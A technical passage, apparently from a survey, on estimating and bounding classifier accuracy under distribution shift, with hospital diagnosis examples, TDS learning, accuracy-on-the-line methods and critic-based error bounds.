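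Sometimes a shift lowers accuracy even though no better model exists. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the more probable one is correct for 95% of clear inputs and 60% of ambiguous ones. The best possible rule is to always give the more probable label. If clear inputs fall from 90% of the total to 30%, the rule's accuracy falls from 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% to 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%. The rule is still the best possible, because the more probable label for each input hasn't changed. Retraining cannot recover any of the 21 points, although more informative inputs, such as an extra laboratory test, might. Estimation still matters, because anyone relying on the old figure would expect 8 or 9 mistakes in every 100 cases and get about 30.

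F and G do not follow this rule because neither is the best possible model. A model that was right on 95% of easy patients and 80% of hard ones would do at least as well as either of them at every hospital.

The last case is diagnosis by flipping a fair coin. When there are two possible answers, the coin is right half the time whichever answer is correct, so its accuracy stays at 50% under covariate shift, label shift, a new definition of the disease or any other change. The coin is useless for diagnosis, even though we can estimate its accuracy perfectly without any target data.

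A developer can make a real model more predictable in the same way, but this lowers its accuracy. If a model gives F's answer half the time and flips a coin otherwise, it is right on 70% of source patients and 65% of target patients. Its accuracy drops by 5 points instead of F's 10, but it is less accurate than F at both hospitals.

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) randomly alter each image, for example by changing its colours, before the model classifies it. The random versions of two similar images overlap heavily, so the model gives similar answers to both. The researchers use this to prove a limit on how much accuracy can change when a shift alters the images by a given amount on average. With Gaussian noise, a shift averaging a quarter of the noise's standard deviation can change accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points.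 Doubling the noise lowers that limit to about 5 points.

More noise also makes images harder to classify, and with enough of it the model's answers would hardly depend on the image, like the coin's answers. Moderate noise can still be worthwhile, because for small shifts the guaranteed accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary model. But the guarantee covers only the noisy version of the model, so a hospital that wanted the guarantee would have to change the model it uses.

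### A proof that seems to equate the two problems

Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying a classifier's accuracy is, in general, as hard as identifying the best predictor, which seems to contradict these cases. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the assumptions, would determine it uniquely.

Suppose a developer knows the full source distribution, including the labels, and Q(x), the distribution of inputs at the target. The developer may also make an assumption about the shift. According to the proposition, without further assumptions, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if this knowledge and any such assumption allow only one possible Q(y | x), the probability of each label given the input.

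One direction is easy. If only one Q(y | x) is possible, the accuracy of any classifier f is

Σ_x Q(x) Q(f(x) | x),

which is the average probability that its answer is correct.

For the other direction, suppose two versions of Q(y | x) are still possible, Q₁ and Q₂, and the labels are 0 and 1. Choose a classifier that answers 0 wherever Q₁ gives label 1 a higher probability than Q₂ does, and answers 1 wherever Q₁ gives it a lower one. Every disagreement between Q₁ and Q₂ then makes this classifier look worse under Q₁. Its error under Q₁ is higher than under Q₂ by

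Σ_x Q(x) |Q₁(1 | x) − Q₂(1 | x)|,

which is more than zero. The developer's data would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them which error is the true one.

The proof depends on choosing the classifier after seeing Q₁ and Q₂. It shows that no method can estimate accuracy for every possible classifier unless Q(y | x) is known. Garg and colleagues state explicitly that they assume nothing about the classifier. A hospital usually has one model, whose accuracy is a single average that may be identifiable even when most of Q(y | x) is not.

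For example, suppose a disease registry shows that 30% of the target hospital's patients have the disease, but not which ones. We then know that a model that always answers "healthy" is right for exactly 70% of them, but the registry doesn't help us diagnose any of them. A more useful example is F's accuracy of 80%, which we can calculate from F's accuracy in each group and the sizes of the groups, without knowing the probability of disease for each kind of record within a group.

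The best predictor can also be identifiable when its accuracy is not. To choose the best label, a developer needs to know only which label is more probable, not how probable it is. Suppose the more probable label for every record is the same at both hospitals, but staff at the target hospital record diagnoses less carefully, by an unknown amount. The developer then knows the best rule, but its measured accuracy at the target could be anywhere from just over 50% to 100%. If a predictor has to output probabilities, however, the best one is Q(y | x), and identifying it is exactly as hard as identifying the accuracy of every possible classifier.

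### One set of records, two possible accuracies

A small example shows what the two problems have in common. Let x be 1 if a patient's test is positive and 0 if it is negative, and let y be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. In the source distribution, half of patients have the disease, and the test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. A model that predicts y = x is right on 90% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones, or 80% overall.

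At the source 60% of tests are positive. At the target the figure is 84%, and the hospital has no diagnoses.

Under covariate shift, a test result means the same at the target as at the source. Of every 100 patients at the source, 45 are sick and test positive, while 15 are healthy and test positive, so a positive result is correct 75% of the time. A negative result is correct 87.5% of the time. At the target, 84% of tests are positive, so the model's accuracy there is 0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5% = 77%.

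Under label shift, the test still detects 90% of sick patients and still gives false alarms for 30% of healthy ones. Since 84% of patients test positive, the share who are sick, q, must satisfy 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.84, so q is 90%. The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%.

| Rule | Accuracy under covariate shift | Accuracy under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 77% | 88% |
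| Always diagnose the disease | 65% | 90% |

The best rule also depends on the kind of shift. Under label shift, the disease is so common that most patients who test negative have it. Of every 100 patients, 16 test negative, and 9 of those are sick. Diagnosing everyone is therefore better than following the test. Under covariate shift, following the test is still best.

Testing more patients would only confirm that 84% are positive. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about models that return a set of possible labels. More unlabelled inputs make the estimate of Q(x) more precise, but they don't show which of the possible relationships between inputs and labels is true. An assumption such as covariate shift or label shift helps because it rules out some of those relationships before anyone collects a target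 label.

In this example, both problems are therefore hard because we don't know which kind of shift occurred. Knowing that would determine both the model's accuracy and the best rule. With slightly different numbers, however, we can know one without knowing the other.

Suppose 72% of the target's tests are positive instead of 84%. The model's accuracy is then 78.5% under covariate shift and 84% under label shift. Following the test is the best rule in both cases, so the hospital knows which rule to use but not how accurate it is.

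Now suppose the test is positive for 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and that 74% of tests at the target are positive. Following the test result gives the right diagnosis 80% of the time under either kind of shift. Under covariate shift, this is because positive and negative results are each correct 80% of the time, as they are at the source. Under label shift, it is because the test is still 80% accurate for both sick and healthy patients. Always diagnosing the disease would be right 90% of the time under label shift, because 90% of patients would have it, but only about 64% of the time under covariate shift. A hospital that doesn't know which shift occurred therefore knows exactly how accurate its model is, but can't tell whether always diagnosing the disease would be more accurate.

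This second variation conflicts with a detail in the work of Garg and colleagues, who state that covariate shift and label shift lead to different errors for every classifier in their example with two bell curves. One term in their derivation has the wrong sign. If the two classes are equally common at the source, a classifier that divides them at the midpoint has the same error under both kinds of shift. Their main conclusion still holds, because most classifiers do not have this symmetry and no single method can be right for all of them under both kinds of shift.

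### Learning that can refuse

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) introduced a framework, TDS learning, that addresses both problems in one procedure. The algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. It either returns a model with a guarantee about its target error or refuses to return one.

The simplest version assumes that a single unknown rule, from a known class of rules, gives the correct label for every input at both source and target. For a chosen error limit ε and a small failure probability δ, the algorithm must satisfy two conditions:

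- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, the model it returns has a target error of at most ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution at the source and target, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without the second condition, an algorithm could meet the first by always refusing.

If ε is 5% and the algorithm accepts, the hospital can expect the model to be wrong on at most 5% of its patients. The true error may be far lower, so this is an upper limit and not an estimate. A refusal means the inputs failed the test, but it does not show that a model trained on the source data would do badly.

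One such test compares moments, which are averages of products of input values. If the inputs are age and temperature, the first moments are average age and average temperature. The second moments are the averages of age squared, temperature squared, and age times temperature. The algorithm returns no model if any moment up to a chosen degree differs too much between source and target. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the source labels, coded as +1 and −1, and returns a model that predicts the polynomial's sign.

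Matching moments between the source and target is enough for certain classes of rule. The proof requires two polynomials that are close together on average at the source, one never below the correct rule and one never above it. The squared difference between any two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, polynomials that are close at the source are also close at the target. The fitted polynomial is close to the upper and lower ones at the source, so it is close to them at the target too. Since the correct rule lies between them, the fitted polynomial is also close to the correct rule at the target.

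The moment test can reject shifts that other methods handle easily. If a record marks easy patients as 1 and hard patients as 0, the average falls from 0.8 at the source hospital to 0.4 at the target, so the test rejects the shift. Importance weighting gives F's exact accuracy in the same situation. The test would also reject a hospital where easy patients were much more common, even though both F and G would do better there.

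For some classes of rules, Klivans and colleagues use a test that allows larger shifts. Suppose the correct rule diagnoses a disease when a laboratory value is above some cutoff, and the source data place the cutoff between 4.9 and 5.1. Every rule consistent with the data gives the same answer outside that interval. If only 1% of target patients fall inside it, the returned rule is wrong on at most 1%, however much the other patients' values have changed. With many inputs, the region where plausible rules disagree can be too large for this test to work, so the researchers sometimes combine the test with moment matching.

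Others have also tried to reduce unnecessary refusals. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) describes algorithms that accept a wide range of target distributions, provided the inputs are neither too spread out nor too concentrated in narrow regions. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an algorithm that rejects individual suspect inputs, then accepts or refuses the whole target distribution based on how many it rejected.

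A hospital might prefer a model that declines to diagnose unusual patients but still works for the rest. PQ learning provides this by returning a model and a selector that decides which patients the model should diagnose. The selector may turn away at most a share ε of source patients, and at most a share ε of target patients may receive a wrong diagnosis. There is no limit on how many target patients the selector may turn away, so at a very different hospital it could reject them all.

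Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient TDS algorithm can be turned into an efficient PQ algorithm if it works for every source distribution, even though refusing a whole hospital seems a much cruder task than refusing individual cases. The reverse was already known. The new result means that earlier evidence that PQ learning is computationally intractable also applies to TDS learning, even for rules that only compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a cutoff. Efficient algorithms for such rules need assumptions about the source inputs, or extra help such as being able to request the label of any chosen source input before seeing the target.

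Certifying a model can be much harder than learning one. Consider monotone rules on d yes-or-no inputs, where changing an input from no to yes can never change the answer from yes to no. When there is no shift, known algorithms can learn such rules to a fixed accuracy in a number of steps that grows roughly like 2 to the power √d. Klivans and colleagues proved that for any algorithm for testable learning with distribution shift (TDS), the exponent must grow in proportion to d. Ignoring constants, 100 inputs would mean about 1,000 steps without a shift and 10³⁰ for TDS. A developer in the TDS setting can't check the learned rule on fresh labelled cases, as they could without a shift, because they have no labelled cases from the target distribution.

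### What the guarantee leaves out

The simplest guarantee assumes that one rule is correct everywhere. The more general version allows noisy labels and changes in the relationship between inputs and labels, but its error bound includes the joint error. This is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single rule in the class can achieve. The joint error is unknown without target labels, as is the β term in the theory behind domain-adversarial training. Klivans and colleagues proved that no TDS algorithm can avoid a term proportional to the joint error.

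Suppose, as an extreme case, that the inputs are the same at both hospitals but every diagnosis is reversed at the target. Completeness requires the algorithm to accept, because the inputs match, yet a model that was perfect at the source would be wrong about every target patient. The guarantee still holds, because any rule's source and target errors add up to 100%, so the joint error is 100% and the limit allows any error rate. Redefining a disease could cause a milder version of the same problem, and a test on the inputs alone would not detect it.

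In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (February 2025), Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues extended TDS learning to neural networks that predict a number, such as a patient's length of stay. They measure error as the square root of the average squared mistake. If their algorithm accepts, its predictor's target error is at most the sum of the lowest source error of any network in the class, the joint error, and a small margin ε.

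The algorithm draws reference inputs from both source and target, and describes any new input by its similarity to each of them. The predictor is a weighted sum of these similarities, fitted to the source labels. The algorithm then draws fresh inputs from both populations and checks whether any weighted sum of the similarities has a noticeably larger average square at the target than at the source. It refuses if one does, or if a target input falls outside the range assumed for the source.

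Some weighted sum of similarities comes close to a network that does well on both populations, but finding it would require target labels, so the test covers all weighted sums. The difference between this one sum and the fitted predictor is also a weighted sum of similarities. If no weighted sum can be much larger at the target than at the source, two predictors that nearly agree at the source must also nearly agree at the target.

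These results make no assumptions about the target inputs, but they require a limit on how extreme the target labels can be. They also require well-behaved source inputs, for example with very few extreme values. The running time is manageable for networks with one hidden layer of a common type. For more general networks, it grows exponentially as the allowed margin ε shrinks.

Despite the paper's title, the algorithm returns a weighted sum of similarities, not a neural network. This predictor does nearly as well as the best network in the class, up to the joint error. The guarantee covers only the predictor the algorithm produces. A hospital could not use the test to certify a network it had bought from a vendor, because that network need not be a weighted sum of those similarities. The original moment-matching method has the same limitation, since its proof applies only to the polynomial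 it fits.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) partly remove this limitation by separating training from testing. One of their tests takes any trained classifier, with its outputs coded as +1 and −1. It compares the source and target averages of products of the input values (the ordinary moments), and of those products multiplied by the classifier's output. If the averages match, the classifier's rate of disagreement with any given rule in the class is at most ε higher on the target than on the source.

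Let f* be the rule with the lowest joint error. The classifier can be wrong about a target patient only if f* is wrong or the two disagree. Its target error is therefore at most f*'s target error plus their rate of disagreement there. If the test accepts, that rate is at most ε higher than at the source, where it cannot exceed the sum of their two error rates. Adding these together gives

target error ≤ classifier's source error + joint error + ε.

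So this kind of test can apply to a model that someone else trained, but the result is still an upper limit that includes the unknown joint error. The test also requires a class of rules with suitable upper and lower polynomials. The main worked-out cases assume the source inputs follow a normal or uniform distribution, which hospital records rarely do. The other tests in the paper need the classifier to have a particular structure.

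Such a limit can be far above the true error, as the example with 84% positive tests shows. Suppose the class contains all four rules that use only the test result: follow it, reverse it, always diagnose the disease, and never diagnose it. The model that follows the test disagrees with the "never" rule on 60% of source patients and 84% of target patients. This 24-point increase is the largest among the four rules, so it takes the place of ε. The model's source error is 20%. The joint error is 43% under covariate shift (20% at the source plus 23% at the target) and 32% under label shift (20% plus 12%). Under covariate shift, the limit on target error is therefore 20 + 43 + 24 = 87%, while the true error is 23%. Under label shift, the limit is 20 + 32 + 24 = 76%, while the true error is 12%.

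*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) replaces the first and last of these terms with a single quantity. For each rule, it subtracts the rule's source error from the rate at which the model disagrees with that rule at the target. The largest result is 84 − 50 = 34 points, again for the "never" rule. This lowers the limits to 77% and 66%. Training can also try to reduce this quantity, because it can be calculated without target labels. The limits are loose here mainly because the medical test is unreliable, which gives every rule a large joint error. They would be much tighter if one rule were nearly perfect at both hospitals.

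F's error is 10% at the source hospital and 20% at the target, so any valid upper limit on its target error must be at least 20%. If a test accepted F at the target, the joint error and ε would have to add up to at least ten percentage points. The target hospital could choose ε, but it would need diagnoses from its own patients to find the joint error.

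## How robustness training affects performance estimates

Most estimators used in practice have no guarantees like those of testable learning. They rely on regularities in how models behave, such as a drop in confidence when mistakes become more common. Robustness training changes how models behave, so it can weaken or strengthen the regularities an estimator relies on.

### Accuracy and agreement on the line

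*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models trained in many different ways. It plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on held-out source data. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line.

The line is straightest on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹, is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. The pattern is then

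Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

R² measures how well the line fits the points and equals 1 when every point is exactly on it. It was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on newly collected photographs, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Neural networks and much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, followed the same line. Longer training, more source data or different settings moved a model along the line without moving it off.

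The pattern has exceptions. On tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%.

If the line holds, a developer who knows a and b can estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. But fitting the line, or even checking that it exists, requires target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this for neural networks by measuring how often two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. When accuracies lay on a line, so did the rates of agreement between pairs of models, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. On the satellite images, for instance, the slopes were 0.952 and 0.954. Agreement did not follow a line when accuracy did not. Nobody has a full explanation for the match, and it does not extend to other kinds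 of model, such as random forests.

Suppose a hospital has several ordinary networks for the same diagnosis. One pair agrees on 90% of source patients and 80% of target patients, and another pair agrees on 80% and 69%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.79 and an intercept of about −0.17. Model F diagnoses 90% of source patients correctly, so its estimated target accuracy is Φ(0.79 × 1.28 − 0.17) = 80%, which matches its actual target accuracy.

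The simpler of Baek and colleagues' two methods, ALine-S, does this calculation with every pair in a collection of models. ALine-D also uses the target agreement of the particular model in question. Write z_P and z_Q for the probits of a model's source and target accuracies, and A_P and A_Q for the rates at which models f₁ and f₂ agree. If both lines hold, subtracting one from the other removes the intercept and leaves

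½[z_Q(f₁) + z_Q(f₂)] = Φ⁻¹(A_Q) + a { ½[z_P(f₁) + z_P(f₂)] − Φ⁻¹(A_P) }.

Only the two target accuracies on the left are unknown, and three or more models give enough equations to solve for each of them.

ALine-D's average error was about two points or less on seven of the eight datasets where the line held. On two datasets where it did not, the error was about five points, compared with 12 for average thresholded confidence (ATC). ALine-D users can also check whether agreement follows a line before trusting the estimate, while ATC has no such check. A developer with only one model can apply ALine-D to versions saved during its training, which gave errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests.

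### Models that leave the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already used such a line to measure robustness. Suppose a shift lowers one model's accuracy from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate after the shift, but it started ten points ahead and has lost nearly all of that lead. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with ordinary models of the same source accuracy. If β(x) is the target accuracy that the line gives for a source accuracy of x, the model's effective robustness is

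ρ(f) = target accuracy of f − β(source accuracy of f).

On the hospital's line, ordinary models with source accuracies of 80% and 90% would have target accuracies of 69% and 80%. The first model is therefore six points above the line and the second is four points below it. A hospital choosing between them would still do slightly better with the second.

A developer of a robustness method wants effective robustness, ρ, to be large, but ρ is also the amount by which the line underestimates the model's target accuracy. G's source accuracy is 86.4%, for which the line gives a target accuracy of about 76%. Its true target accuracy is 83.2%, so ρ is about 7.5 points. If the hospital requires 81%, it would reject G because of this estimate, although G meets the requirement and F does not.

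A fitted line can help estimate performance again if the robust models follow a line of their own. For wildlife photographs, Miller and colleagues found one line for models pretrained on ImageNet and another for models trained from scratch, although the fit was much weaker for those trained from scratch (R² of 0.54, against 0.88 for the pretrained models). To use a separate line, a developer needs to fit it to several models trained by the same method, without including ordinary models.

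Few methods have moved models far from the line. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, and 86 of the models used a technique meant to make them robust. On new collections of photographs, most of these 86 stayed close to the line. Their accuracy was easy to predict because the techniques had done little to make them more robust. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, which were one or two percentage points above the line, though another model trained on 300 million images was slightly below it.

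On two video datasets, adversarial training made accuracy under distribution shift harder to predict from standard accuracy, without improving it. The test scored each model by its worst answer among nearly identical frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on the other, meaning their accuracy was that far above the line that predicts it from standard accuracy. Yet for one common type of network, accuracy on the same test was on average 8.5 and 0.7 points lower with adversarial training than without it.

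### Benchmarks that cannot show the benefit of robustness

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of these benchmarks do not contain the kind of shift that would penalize a model for using a spurious feature. If they are right, accuracy on the line, where the models that do best on the source also do best on the target, is not good evidence that spurious correlations are rarely a problem.

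An invented example based on coloured digits shows how this happens. A digit's shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time in every distribution, and its colour indicates it 90% of the time in the source distribution. One model predicts from shape alone, another from colour alone, and a third from colour on a random half of the images and shape on the rest.

| Share of images on which the model follows colour | Source accuracy | Target accuracy if colour is right 80% of the time | Target accuracy if colour is right 60% of the time |
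|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 82.5% | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| All | 90% | 80% | 60% |

At the first target, colour has become less reliable and the model that depends on it has lost ten points but is still the most accurate of the three, so the line slopes upwards. A method that taught models to ignore colour would lower their accuracy at this target, even if it worked as intended. At the second target, the line slopes downwards and the method would help. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, such methods in general help only if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes weak enough on the target.

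Salaudeen and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. Accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold, but most of the leading datasets they checked still showed it. Ordinary training often has the highest target accuracy on such datasets, so these benchmarks cannot show whether a new method has removed a model's dependence on spurious features. For better tests, the researchers suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations in real data.

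A developer whose model will only ever face one target can fairly argue that a correlation that still helps on real data from that target is not harmful there, and that models that use it should score higher on the benchmark. This argument does not help someone who wants to know what would happen at a hospital where the correlation reverses.

The same benchmarks are the easiest for estimators that use the line, so a low estimation error on them is weak evidence that an estimator would work under the shifts that robustness training targets. In *ODP-Bench*, confidence methods also did worst on groups where a spurious correlation did not hold.

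### Failures hidden in the average

Even if the line holds for a whole target dataset, it can fail for most of the people in it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found such cases with a method called OODSelect. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on the same source data and recorded which target cases each one got right. For a chosen number of cases S, they then searched for the subset on which source and target accuracy had the lowest correlation:

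min_s corr(source accuracy, accuracy on the cases in s), subject to s containing S cases.

There are too many subsets to try every one, so the method lets each case be partly included and adjusts the proportions step by step. The researchers used some of the models to choose the subset and others to measure the correlation. This guards against choosing a subset for which the correlation holds only among the models used in the search.

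The most striking result came from models that judged whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The source combined four collections of X-rays, and the target was a fifth, with 71,433 images. Across models, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 on the full target. On a subset of 55,000 images, or 77% of the target, it was −0.60, so models that did better on the source tended to do worse on this subset.

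Both figures can be true because a large gain on a few patients can outweigh a small loss on many. If one model is two points worse than another on 77% of patients but 20 points better on the rest, it is three points better overall.

The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation (below −0.3) ranged from 6% of a set of sketches to about half of a set of online comments. For tissue images from two hospitals, it was 25% and 40%. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not simply picking difficult or mislabelled cases. On the X-rays, the negative correlation weakened but persisted when the researchers chose the subset with one family of networks and tested it with another.

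It is harder to say what the selected patients have in common. In the X-ray subset, a catch-all category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common than in the full target (68% versus 61%). Most of the other datasets lack the records needed to make this comparison.

OODSelect needs target labels, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate performance on unlabelled patients. But its results imply that an estimate from the line may be right for all patients together and wrong for a clinic that mostly sees patients like those in the subset. A robustness method that helped the clinic's patients could also appear to fail if it lowered the overall average.

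### Noisy labels can reverse the line

How models are trained also affects whether target accuracy rises or falls with source accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, some deliberately mislabelled, until the networks fitted every training example. They then tested them on correctly labelled digits whose colours predicted the label less reliably. Source and target accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose.

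They found the same reversal in satellite images, using a version of the data that linked the type of object to its region. They trained more than 400 models and, in the noisy version, gave each training image a 50% chance of label noise. Among networks that fitted all of these labels, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. The relationship was positive when the labels were clean. It was also positive, but weaker, when early stopping or another method kept the networks from fitting every noisy label. Early stopping had also made group DRO work on the celebrity photographs, so a single training choice can affect both a model's robustness and how useful the line is for estimating performance.

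Networks have to use irrelevant details to memorize wrong labels, and those details can change at the target. Sanyal and colleagues analyse this for a linear classifier that uses k irrelevant features. The weights on these features have sizes between τ and M. A shift changes only these features, with a spread of σ, and on average moves them against the classifier's weights by at least γ. If C is the highest score that the classifier gives any case, the probability that the shift changes a given positive answer to negative is at least

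1 − exp( −k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²) ),

provided that C is no more than kτγ.

When τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 20, the shift reverses at least 22% of positive answers with 50 irrelevant features and at least 99% with 100. The classifier's source accuracy could be the same in both cases. More data does not necessarily help, because it also contains more wrong labels to memorize. In a simulation with noisy labels, extra source data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy.

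A 50% noise rate is extreme, and spurious correlations without noise did not reverse the line's slope in these experiments. Still, a developer who assumes that the line slopes upwards could misjudge models trained on badly labelled records. If they have unlabelled target data, they can at least check whether agreement still follows a line.

### An upper limit from a critic

Methods based on lines need several models, but in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a second classifier, a critic, to find out how badly a single finished model could be doing. The critic is trained to agree with the model on source patients and disagree with it as much as possible on target patients. If a critic can do this, the source data don't rule out that the model is wrong about many target patients.

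To derive the bound, let d_P(f, c) and d_Q(f, c) be the shares of source and target patients on whom model f and critic c give different answers. Their disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(f, c) = d_Q(f, c) − d_P(f, c).

Suppose that a single rule y* gives the correct label for every record at both hospitals. The model's error is then its rate of disagreement with y*, so

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)] = R_P(f) + Δ(f, y*).

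Nobody knows y*. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the trained critic has at least as large a discrepancy as the true rule, or Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, c). Substituting this gives

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + Δ(f, c).

Suppose a critic for F disagrees with it on 3% of source patients and 18% of target patients. F's source error is 10%, so the upper limit on its target error is 10% + 18% − 3% = 25%. F's true target error is 20%. The assumption holds because the true rule's discrepancy (20% − 10% = 10 points) is smaller than the critic's (18% − 3% = 15 points).

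The argument for the assumption is that the critic was trained specifically to make F fail at the target, while the true diagnoses were not chosen for that purpose. The true rule may be more complex than any permitted critic, but the method only needs a critic whose discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's.

With finite samples, the bound also needs an allowance for chance. For n_P source and n_Q target patients who were not used to train the critic, the allowance is

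√[ (n_P + 4n_Q) log(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q) ],

where δ is the permitted probability that chance makes the bound fail. With δ = 1% and 1,000 patients from each hospital, it adds 10.7 points to the limit. With 10,000 from each, it adds 3.4.

The critic is a linear classifier that uses either the model's internal features or its logits, the raw scores for each label. Training penalizes the critic when its predictions differ from the model's on source patients and when they match the model's on target patients. Using logits allows fewer possible critics, so it usually gives a tighter limit.

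### How matched features defeat the critic

Domain-adversarial training makes source and target features hard to tell apart, which also restricts the critic. To see why, turn the model and its critic into a domain classifier that answers "source" when they agree and "target" when they disagree. On equal numbers of source and target patients, its accuracy is

½[1 − d_P(f, c)] + ½ d_Q(f, c) = ½[1 + Δ(f, c)].

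A critic with a discrepancy of 15 points would therefore identify the hospital 57.5% of the time. If, after training, no classifier can identify the hospital from the features more than 50% of the time, no critic that uses those features can have a discrepancy above zero. The true rule's discrepancy can still be above zero because the rule depends on the full record, including information that the features have lost.

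In the earlier example of matched features, a model that makes no errors at the source hospital misses the disease in at least 30 of every 100 patients at the target hospital. Because the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, every critic disagrees with the model equally often at each. The limit on target error is therefore 0% plus the allowance for chance, even though the true error is at least 30%.

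Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this problem from the derivation and tested for it on 11 image datasets. They compared two domain-adversarial methods with ordinary training and two other ways of adapting to unlabelled data. They measured each estimator's average error in percentage points and its coverage, the share of cases where the true error is no higher than the predicted error.

| Estimator | Average error, other training | Average error, domain-adversarial | Coverage, other training | Coverage, domain-adversarial |
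|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 10.9 | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 8.4 | 30.0% | 18.3% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 8.1 | 25.6% | 18.3% |
| Critic, using features | 28.1 | 19.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Critic, using logits | 15.0 | 9.4 | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Critic, using logits, no allowance for chance | 8.3 | 6.4 | 75.6% | 41.7% |

With the logits, the limit held in 98.9% of cases for other kinds of training but only 75.0% for domain-adversarial models, though its average error fell from 15.0 to 9.4 points. Both results can occur because the limit is usually well above the true error. Restricting the critic lowers the limit, which brings it closer to the true error in most cases but puts it below the true error in some. That might suit someone who wants a good estimate, but not a hospital that wants a safe upper limit.

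ATC became worse on both measures, and its coverage was already low without domain-adversarial training. An estimator equally likely to err in either direction would have coverage of about 50%, so ATC's 30.0% means that it usually overstated accuracy. When the logit bound failed on a domain-adversarial model, it understated the error by 5.3 points on average, compared with 10.0 for ATC. The feature version never failed, but its average error of 19 or 28 points limits its use.

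The two groups contain different models with different true errors, so matched features may not explain the whole difference. The table also does not show whether domain-adversarial training made the models more accurate.

Rosenfeld and Garg also tried to raise the coverage of the other estimators by scaling or shifting their predictions. They chose each correction using all but one dataset and tested it on the remaining one. The corrected estimators came close to the desired coverage but did not reach it, and their average errors became larger than the critic's.

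### Allowing for patients seen at both hospitals

The critic can be too pessimistic about patients who are common at both hospitals. If a type of patient makes up 30% of each population, a critic that disagrees with the model on all of them adds 30 percentage points to both d_P and d_Q. The discrepancy doesn't change, so training doesn't clearly favor agreement. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) found that training often produced critics that disagreed more than necessary.

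Their version first trains a domain classifier to estimate the probability that a patient came from the target hospital. When training the critic, it weights each target patient by that probability. Disagreement on patients who resemble source patients then counts for less, so the critic can agree with the model about them. The method assumes that, among patients typical of both hospitals, the model is wrong no more often at the target than at the source. A new definition of the disease could easily violate this assumption, as it could violate Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption of a single correct rule.

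Mishra and Liu tested both bounds on most of the same image datasets and on online comments. Without domain-adversarial training, the new version reduced the average error of the logit bound from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but its coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. With domain-adversarial training, the average error fell from 8.8 to 7.4 points and coverage from 75.0% to 73.3%.

The new bound has an extra weakness when training has matched the features across hospitals. The domain classifier cannot tell the hospitals apart, so it treats target patients as well represented at the source. This lowers the bound, which is justified only if the features have kept the information that matters for the diagnosis. When the new bound failed on domain-adversarial models, it understated the error by 7.4 points on average, compared with 5.0 for the original.

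### When adaptation makes estimation easier

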